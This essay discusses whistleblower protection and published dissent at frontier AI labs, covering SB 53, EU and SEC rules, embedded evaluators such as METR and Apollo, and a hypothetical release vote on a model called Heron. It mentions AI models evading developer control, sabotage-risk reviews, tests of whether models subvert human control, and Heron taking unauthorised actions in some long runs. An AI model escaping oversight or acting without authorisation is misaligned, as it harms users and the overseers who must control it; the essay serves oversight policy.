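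In NAVEX's data, companies substantiated about half of the reports from people who gave their names and about a third of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may be wrong more often, or investigators may find it harder to ask them questions. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, a separate study of more than two million reports by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, found that managers were more likely to believe employees who passed on what someone else had said than employees who had seen the problem themselves. The simpler explanation is that substantiation rates depend on what managers find credible as well as on what is true. Second-hand reports may also be more accurate, though Ilya Sutskever's experience with his dossier at OpenAI suggests otherwise.

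### From misconduct to technical judgement

Most hotline reports have little in common with an engineer's doubt about a launch. In Stubben and Welch's data, 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Investigating a false expense claim means checking a past event against a rule, usually with receipts, but an engineer who says a model needs another month of testing is estimating a risk. Even after the model is released, there may be no evidence to show whether the engineer was right.

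The closest category in NAVEX's figures is product quality and safety, where companies substantiated 69% of reports in 2025, up from 46% in 2022. Employees can hardly have become that much better at spotting faulty products in three years, so the mix of reports or the way companies handled them must have changed. The 2025 rate may also be a poor guide to AI companies, because the database includes many retailers, hospitals and food manufacturers. A laboratory can test a batch of food for contamination, but no comparable test yet exists for bad intentions in a frontier model.

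Independent investigators are also harder to find for technical disputes. A company looking into a theft can usually find someone who had nothing to do with it, but when a researcher says the company's safety tests are inadequate, the people best qualified to judge are often those who designed the tests. Michael Peck ran into the same problem when the NRC chose a panel on earthquakes.

The evidence about selection applies best to AI. Fear of losing a job, the chance of a reward and the amount of outside scrutiny all affect which warnings people hear about, in AI as in accounting. The percentages, such as 44% in NAVEX's report and 24% in ASIC's, are poor estimates of how often AI researchers' warnings are right.

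### The record that would give a true rate

To measure how often technical dissenters are right, someone would need a list of every dissent at a company over some period, with each one recorded as it was raised. The list would have to include dissents that managers accepted, employees withdrew or everyone later forgot.

Each entry would follow the rule behind the grades above, except that both sides would agree in advance on what evidence would settle the claim. A test result on a fixed version of the model might settle a claim about capability. Safety claims need a probability and a time limit, so that graders can check many of them together. If engineers are well calibrated, about ten of every hundred serious failures they rate 10% likely should occur.

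The record should also contain the company's own prediction on the same question. If dissenters were right in 40% of cases and management overruled all of them, management was right in only 60%, which makes the dissenters' record look less poor than it does alone. The record should also include what the company did next, because a warning that leads to a fix can no longer come true. Graders could then use saved logs and model versions to judge such a warning by whether the fault existed when the employee reported it, rather than by whether anyone was hurt.

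The graders should not work for the company, and as far as possible they should see the claim and the evidence without knowing who made the claim or whether it became famous. Grading a random sample of 100 dissents that the evidence can settle would be enough to estimate the true rate to within about ten percentage points, or about six if the rate were near 10%. Random selection matters more than sample size because it gives a forgotten, mistaken warning the same chance of being graded as one that ended up in court.

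## Legal protection for AI employees who report concerns

Dissent goes on record only if staff are willing to speak, and American staff often risk their jobs by doing so. In most states, a private company may dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws forbid some retaliatory firings, but most protect only people who report illegal acts. In 2024, OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week. No American law set a minimum time for testing, so an employee who complained to a regulator would have struggled to name a violation.

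The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even when nobody has broken a law, but it applies only to government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that employees of private AI companies need the same standard, because many of the worst risks of frontier AI are not yet illegal.

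### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Before SB 53, a lab that released a model without following its own safety policy might have broken no law. The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators weakened that ban before passing the bill by exempting statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

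The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects staff in two tiers. Any employee with a California contract can report a violation of SB 53. That right comes from section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, the general whistleblower law that Satrajit Chatterjee is using against Google. Only a "covered employee" can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. It is unclear how far this definition extends beyond dedicated safety teams. For example, an engineer who trains models may be the first to notice a danger but not be responsible for assessing it.

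The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
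- by evading the control of its developer or user

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from such a risk, but does not have to be right. A flaw almost certain to injure 40 people would not qualify, while a much less likely one that could injure 60 might.

A covered employee may report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the report. To use this channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than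 reasonable cause. But an employee who reports anonymously may still be identifiable if only a few people knew about the problem, such as a failed test.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to FindLaw, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy before the trial and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from reporting concerns. The employee can recover lawyers' fees and seek remedies under other California laws, but SB 53 offers no reward for reporting.

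### Three people at one lab

Suppose three people work for a large frontier lab in San Francisco. A safety researcher finds that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and tells the Attorney General. An engineer tells a reporter that the lab's coding assistant completes 60% of the tasks in its advertised test, not the 90% the company claims. A freelance contractor the lab hired to test the new model finds the same pathogen problem and also tells the Attorney General.

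California's SB 53 protects researchers whose job is to assess the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they report to the right recipient. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of these incidents, but it is not on the law's list of recipients for covered employees reporting a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 does not protect the engineer, because reporters are not among the recipients it lists and a coding assistant's score has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 doesn't either, because it does not cover disclosures to the press. The engineer could safely have taken the same figures to a regulator or a manager, since an exaggerated advertisement may well be illegal. Federal labour law lets many employees talk publicly about pay and working conditions, but it usually doesn't protect attacks on the quality of an employer's product.

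SB 53 protects only employees, so it does not cover a contractor who knows as much as an employed researcher and reports to the same official. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The contractor might still argue that the lab should have classified the job as employment, since California treats many freelancers as employees, but it would be risky to rely on winning that argument after losing the work.

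### Europe, New York and the SEC

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive would give the contractor more protection. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger may be a breach. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an encrypted online tool through which people can report breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

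The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. The person must generally have reported to an authority first and received no adequate response within three months, or six in some cases. People can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authority would probably fail to act or would expose them to retaliation. These exceptions might protect a European researcher with evidence of an imminent attack, but probably not an engineer complaining about a benchmark score. Someone in California can also report to the AI Office, but European protection is of little use if a Californian employer fires them there.

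Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but Britain's whistleblower law covers reports of danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. It also overrides contract terms that would stop someone from making a protected report. The law therefore limits the lifelong non-disparagement clause in the London staff's contracts, though they would need to know this to benefit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as illegal acts. Section 740 has no 50-person threshold and covers individual contractors. But workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer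 before telling an authority, and the law does not protect disclosures to reporters.

Securities law offers the most useful American protection for employees who report misleading claims. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements was based on this rule, which applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

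The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Its largest award was $279 million. SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million, so even if California paid 30%, an informant could earn at most $300,000 from one violation, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.

The engineer with the 60% figure could therefore report it to the SEC if the company had used the false 90% to sell shares. But legal protection depends on who receives the report. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the strongest protection against retaliation, which includes double back pay, applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. Staff at listed companies have separate protection when they report fraud to a manager, and this now covers staff at Anthropic and SpaceX. It does not cover reports to the press.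 In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

### The federal bills

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). It would protect people who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation could be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

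The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report concerns to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses and legal costs. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department, and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration.

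The bill would probably have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner from punishment by OpenAI for showing directors his security memo, because the bill's definition of a vulnerability covers weak defences against theft. But it would not have protected him for sharing a different document with outside researchers.

Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has almost the same remedies and also covers contractors. The main difference is that it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. It separately protects disclosures covered by the law for government employees, which includes substantial and specific dangers. Courts could read this as extending the same standard to private AI staff or as covering only government employees. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law might therefore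 have to go to court to find out whether they are protected.

As far as is known, neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no progress on S. 1792 after its introduction. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate then failed, in a 50–46 vote, to begin debating its version of that bill, according to POGO, a federal government watchdog. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's. Negotiators could add the whistleblower terms to the final text, but there is no sign that they have.

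In July, the sponsors of the House draft introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, risk frameworks and incident reports but does not mention whistleblowers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no later action.

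The proposals would affect SB 53 differently. S. 1792 contains nothing that overrides state law, so Californians would gain a second set of rights. The June draft would block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not general laws. Section 1102.5 would remain enforceable because it applies to every employer. SB 53's whistleblower section applies only to frontier developers, so it could be blocked, depending on whether a court treats a rule about retaliation as a rule about developing models.

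Staff could also lose protection indirectly if federal law cancelled a lab's duty under SB 53 to follow its safety framework, because reporting a breach of the framework would no longer mean reporting a violation of California law. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect because, according to BillTrack50, it would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating another AI safety bill in September and that the draft would also override state AI laws.

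### Known use of the channels

Nobody is publicly known to have sued under SB 53's whistleblower section. Devin Kim left xAI before the section took effect. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 made their case in a public letter, and there is no sign that they have brought a claim under SB 53. The complaint about OpenAI's agreements is the best-known report to the SEC by AI staff. The SEC keeps informants' identities confidential, so other employees may have reported without anyone outside the agency finding out.

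As far as is known, the EU's AI Office has not published a count of the reports it has received. California's Attorney General must start publishing anonymised totals of such reports in 2027. If the total is zero, staff may still have had concerns, but they probably knew about the channel, because SB 53 requires labs to notify covered employees of their rights.

### The case for wider protection

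In a letter supporting S. 1792, twenty-two organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, argued that past disclosures by technology workers were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal" (quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). This is largely true of the AI cases. For instance, Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India broke a rule about safety reviews that Microsoft and OpenAI had set themselves, but no known law.

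SB 53's threshold would exclude some serious warnings. Ryan Beiermeister, for example, was worried about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation, which could fail disastrously without involving a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. Section 1102.5 would cover her concerns only if she had reasonable cause to think the company was breaking a law. A wider law could give her a hearing at which OpenAI had to produce its evidence, though it would not settle why the company dismissed her.

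It is harder to say whether the law would protect the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. If assessing such risks was their job, SB 53 might cover their emails, but they would have to show reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but is not known to have injured anyone, and its cost was probably far below $1 billion. Under S. 1792, they could argue more simply that OpenAI had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues also cite the break-in, noting that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who warned the government about it in advance.

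### Trade secrets, security and bad faith

Companies can reasonably worry that staff will use safety reports as a pretext to give away valuable secrets. All the American laws and bills reduce this risk by protecting only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official or a lawyer. But that immunity does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 might therefore protect a researcher's job after such a report, while the researcher could still face a federal claim for including a model's design in it. Congress could extend the immunity to these reports without letting anyone publish the design.

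Security is a stronger objection, because a secret about model weights or pathogens can do harm if even one wrong person obtains it. S. 1792 would let staff describe a security flaw to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and few of their offices are equipped to protect a frontier lab's most sensitive files. Congress could amend the bill to require staff to send technical details to a single secure office, while still letting them tell any member that a problem exists.

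Some people will also abuse a wider law. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety report first and then call the dismissal retaliation. The company would need clear and convincing evidence that poor work was the real reason. A company that had recorded the poor work before the report would usually have that evidence, but it would still have to pay lawyers to present it. S. 1792 uses the complaint procedure from aviation law, which lets an employer recover at most $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint. That is too little to deter a well-paid engineer. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

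S. 1792 also defines AI so broadly that it would cover disputes at banks and hospitals as well as at frontier labs. Its sponsors may want that, but the extra cases could slow the Labor Department's work on the few that concern catastrophic risks.

These objections don't justify leaving out contractors. A contractor who has already seen the model puts its secrets at no more risk by telling the Attorney General than an employee does. Lowering SB 53's 50-person threshold would bring in more mistaken reports, but dismissing a mistaken report does far less harm than missing a correct one about a dangerous model. Protecting leaks to the press is harder to justify, because nobody can take back a published secret. The EU's compromise, which generally requires people to report to an authority before going to the press, seems better than either a general right to leak or no protection.

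### The routes that remain exposed

The table assumes that each law applies where the person works, and that the researcher and contractor choose an authority the law recognises.

| Law or proposal | Researcher reports a catastrophic risk | Engineer tells a reporter about an exaggerated claim | Contractor reports the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |
| New York's section 740 | Usually protected after telling the employer | Exposed | Usually protected after telling the employer |
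| EU directive | Protected if it concerns a breach of EU law | Exposed in most cases | Protected if it concerns a breach of EU law |
| SEC rules | Protected only if it concerns a securities violation | Exposed | May report a securities violation and earn a reward, but has less certain protection from dismissal |
| S. 1792 (not law) | Protected | Exposed | Protected |
| Section 113 (draft) | Clearly protected only if it concerns a breach of federal law | Exposed | Clearly protected only if it concerns a breach of federal law |

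American law therefore mainly protects reports that the public may never see. Of the 34 graded claims, 24 reached the public at least partly through a leak or an interview, and none of these American laws or bills protects either. People who reveal confidential information after resigning or in an open letter are equally unprotected. A company can still sue former employees, and whether it can threaten their shares depends mostly on their contracts.

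Even when a company has approved talks with an outside evaluator such as METR, a researcher who shares more than the company agreed to has no clear protection under SB 53 or S. 1792, because the evaluator is neither a government authority nor a manager. A conversation of this kind was at issue in Tomek Korbak's dismissal.

Engineers are better protected when their disclosure is compelled, because a confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse them from answering a court's questions. But one of the most useful compelled disclosures, the California DMV's memo about Tesla, became public through the state's public-records law, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from that law. The exemption protects people who report and the secrets they describe. However, if a researcher at a frontier lab gave the Attorney General the kind of information CJ Moore gave the DMV, nobody could obtain the report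 through a public-records request.

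## How frontier labs could publish internal disagreement credibly

A frontier lab can publish its staff's disagreements without a new law, but it needs to convince readers that it has included the serious ones. The lab pays the dissenters, keeps the documents and runs the website, so if it wanted to look open, it could release a mild objection and withhold a damaging one.

### What makes a disclosure credible

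For published dissent to be credible, the dissenter has to write it. A manager who summarises the objection "these tests cannot detect deception" can easily turn it into "some reviewers wanted more testing", and may sincerely think the two mean the same.

For published dissent to be credible, management must have no veto over it. A veto reduces the value even of the documents management allows through, because readers cannot tell whether it blocked less favourable ones. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked the review, but that it redacted nothing and its comments led only to minor changes. That is reassuring about this review, but readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have let METR publish a much harsher one.

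The lab must mark every redaction, because readers may not otherwise know that anything is missing. A label such as "method for bypassing a safeguard" shows readers roughly what was removed. Someone outside management must check that each redaction is justified.

Readers also need to be able to tell silence from agreement. "No reviewer objected" could mean that twelve people approved a release, or that two approved and nobody asked the other ten. The lab can make clear which it was by publishing how many people it asked, how many answered and how many abstained.

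Finally, an outsider needs some way to check the disclosure, such as reading the original objection, questioning its author or repeating the disputed test. These conditions help readers judge whether the disagreement is real and fully disclosed, but a dissent that meets them all can still be wrong.

### What the labs do now

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can take concerns to managers or an anonymous hotline, and the policy forbids retaliation. OpenAI is not known to have published any of the concerns staff have raised, or said how many it has received.

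Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and advises whether its safeguards are good enough. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the advice, without the most sensitive details. They could then compare the advice with what OpenAI tells the public, but they would still need permission to reveal any discrepancy.

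Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, give staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches. In the 2025 version, reports go to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if they concern that executive. The board hears about substantial cases and overall trends, but the public does not. Because the channel is for breaches, it does not cover a researcher's objection that the policy itself is too lax.

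Anthropic came closer to publishing dissent in October 2025, when it published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and two reviews of that report. METR wrote one review, and an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments wrote the other. Both reviewers broadly accepted that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the reasoning. Unusually, the internal team's criticisms appeared in its own document. But Anthropic employs the team, and readers could not tell whether anyone had softened the text.

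METR has since been better able to check. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR considered about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including a draft of the company's internal review, five passages missing from the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone who has read the draft can notice if an objection later disappears. METR (2026) also published its original review alongside the updated one and described the differences.

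Anthropic has reported small staff polls in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. In November 2025, it asked 18 employees whether Claude Opus 4.5 could replace an entry-level remote researcher, and none thought it could. In February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do this within three months, given better tools, and again nobody said yes.

Anthropic told readers more by publishing the question, the sample size and the result than it would have by stating that staff agreed. But 18 people is a very small sample. Even if 15% of all staff had disagreed, a random sample of that size would have included none of them about one time in 20, and this sample was not random. The polls also covered what the models could do, not whether Anthropic should release them.

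Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish less. Internal councils at Google DeepMind review its plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and a leadership team at Meta can approve a model or ask for more tests, but neither company is known to publish its reviewers' objections. xAI says in its 2025 risk framework that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, though the law already protects much of that reporting.

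Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR needed each company's approval to disclose non-public information. The report assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, so it is weak evidence of whether staff agreed with their managers.

### What embedded assessors may publish

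In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models rather than the companies' internal practices. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge which findings were relevant.

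Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work on those terms. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The details below also draw on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

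| Assessor | Scope | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Its own reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably a test of its monitoring | Its findings, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control; six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
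| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | One report, after redactions, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Lessons as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It will have to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, though it can tell the public what OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most, because the models that worried staff in 2026 were often unreleased. Under these terms, Transluce could not have published its results on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved.

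Both labs can redact confidential information, and METR, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

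Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but could not assess it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a serious weakness because there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. METR has to use its judgement on questions where experts disagree, whereas a financial auditor can apply established rules.

METR's access still exposed a useful discrepancy between Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible,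 but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this clear disagreement under its own name, but as an outsider. It is not known whether anyone at Anthropic had made the same argument.

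Timing is another difference. METR published its October assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication and wants time to fix problems first. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a disagreement about whether the tests were adequate, especially if the delay lasts until after the model's release.

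OpenAI's terms are most restrictive about what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can test a model to check an engineer's claim that it deceives its users, but no test of the model will confirm that five colleagues opposed its release. For that, Apollo would need documents or OpenAI's confirmation, though it could tell readers if OpenAI refused to confirm the claim.

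NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must inform OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Requiring Apollo to give notice may protect secrets, but it also lets OpenAI identify the employees who would most want to speak in confidence.

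Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators are better for hearing dissent. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as people who can follow internal decisions and speak directly to employees. But the company acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Access does not make an assessor independent. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The social ties are a good reason to use several assessors with different backgrounds, but they do not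 make METR's findings wrong, and METR's review disagreed with Anthropic on an important point.

### Interviews, polls and protection for assessors

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that assessors work inside labs continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. If a lab refused them information, it would have to explain why. One senior employee would be accountable for the lab's response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, as the system matures, to a government body. Transluce already has part of this arrangement. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

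An assessor whose work the lab can end at any time may still avoid conflict with the lab. A fixed contract would help, particularly one that let the assessor publish a closing statement if the lab ended the work early. Employees need protection too, because American whistleblower law does not clearly cover someone who tells an approved evaluator more than the company intended. A lab could promise in writing not to punish employees for answering an assessor's questions honestly. OpenAI's dismissals have made such a promise more valuable. The lab could also require the assessor to keep anything outside the agreed scope confidential.

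Compliance reviews could include confidential interviews. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. The risk would be smaller if the reviewer chose whom to interview and spoke to everyone on a small team, so that nobody could infer a person's views from seeing them interviewed. Homewood and colleagues also suggest giving staff a lightly redacted copy of the report under a non-disclosure agreement. Interviewees could then tell the reviewer if the report misrepresented them. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Charnock and colleagues note, so some labs will soon have a regular occasion for such interviews.

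An anonymous poll before a release would also reach people who would never ask for an interview. An outside organisation should run it and ask a narrow question, such as whether the tests so far justify releasing the model. Suppose 120 of 200 eligible employees reply and 18 say no. That is 15% of those who replied, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 9%, if the other 80 would all have said yes, to 49%, if they would all have said no. Publishing only the 15% would hide most of the uncertainty.

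To show why those 18 people said no, which a poll cannot do, a lab could attach dissent statements to its decisions, as the NRC attaches objections to its documents. The Federal Reserve does this briefly when it changes interest rates, naming the committee members who voted against the decision and stating what they would have preferred.

### A release with three dissents

Suppose a lab called Corrin plans to release a model called Heron on 15 June. Twelve reviewers will vote on it. Corrin named them in January, before anyone knew how Heron would perform, so it could not choose people who already liked the model.

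On 1 June the reviewers read the test results and vote separately, before any discussion. Their votes go to Corrin and an embedded assessor at the same time. Eight favour release and four oppose it. When they meet the next day, one of the four changes sides after learning that engineers have fixed and repeated a failed test, so the final vote is nine to three.

The three dissenters have until 5 June to write their statements. Two of them sign a joint statement objecting that Corrin tested Heron on tasks of up to eight hours, although customers will let it run for days. They predict that Heron will do something its user has not authorised in at least 5% of runs longer than 24 hours. The majority predicts less than 1%. Both sides agree that the assessor will settle the matter by checking 1,000 randomly chosen long runs from the first 60 days.

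The remaining dissenter writes that hackers can easily bypass one of Heron's safeguards, and explains how. Corrin's security staff want to remove 90 words. The assessor agrees to remove the 40 that an attacker could use, on condition that Corrin restores them once it has fixed the safeguard. The chief executive reads everything and decides to release Heron anyway, as the rules allow. Corrin publishes this annex with the system card:

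| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should Corrin release Heron on 15 June with its current safeguards? |
| Entitled to vote | 12 |
| Vote before discussion | 8 for, 4 against, no abstentions |
| Final vote | 9 for, 3 against, no abstentions |
| Reason for the changed vote | Engineers fixed and repeated a failed test |
| Dissents | Two statements in full, one signed by two reviewers |
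| Redactions | 40 words on bypassing a safeguard; the assessor agrees that they are dangerous and do not alter the argument |
| Management's reply | The majority's answer and the chief executive's reasons |
| Evidence to come | Unauthorised actions in 1,000 long runs; the dissenters predict at least 5%, the majority less than 1% |

The dissenters could ask Corrin to withhold their names from the public, but colleagues would probably guess who they were because there are only twelve reviewers. Corrin's promise not to retaliate would protect them better than anonymity.

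In late August the assessor finds unauthorised actions in 31 of the 1,000 runs, or 3.1%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. The dissenters' prediction is partly right, because the problem was real but smaller than they expected, and the majority's is wrong. Corrin publishes both grades, which will help readers judge how far to trust each side's estimates next time.

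### Objections

Publication may change what people are willing to say. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay. In a 2008 study, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that committee members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Corrin's reviewers might soften their objections in the same way, or exaggerate them to impress the public. Voting before the discussion makes it harder for reviewers to follow the boss, and those who exaggerate in a numerical prediction risk being proved wrong. Corrin could also keep the discussion private while publishing the votes and statements.

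A lab could stage a dissent by encouraging one reviewer to raise a harmless objection. Naming the reviewers early only partly prevents this, since the lab still picks them. An anonymous poll of safety staff would be a useful check. If 40% opposed a release that the reviewers had approved unanimously, the reviewers did not represent their colleagues. After several years, readers could also see whether a dissent had ever delayed or changed a release, and they would have reason to suspect a lab whose reviewers always objected but never changed anything.

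Outside assessors somewhat increase the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March attackers stole a key and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Labs can reduce the risk by limiting what assessors take off site and restricting which companies they can join afterwards, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. The dissent statements add little risk because dissenters write them for publication, and Heron's annex would not give a competitor enough information to build Heron.

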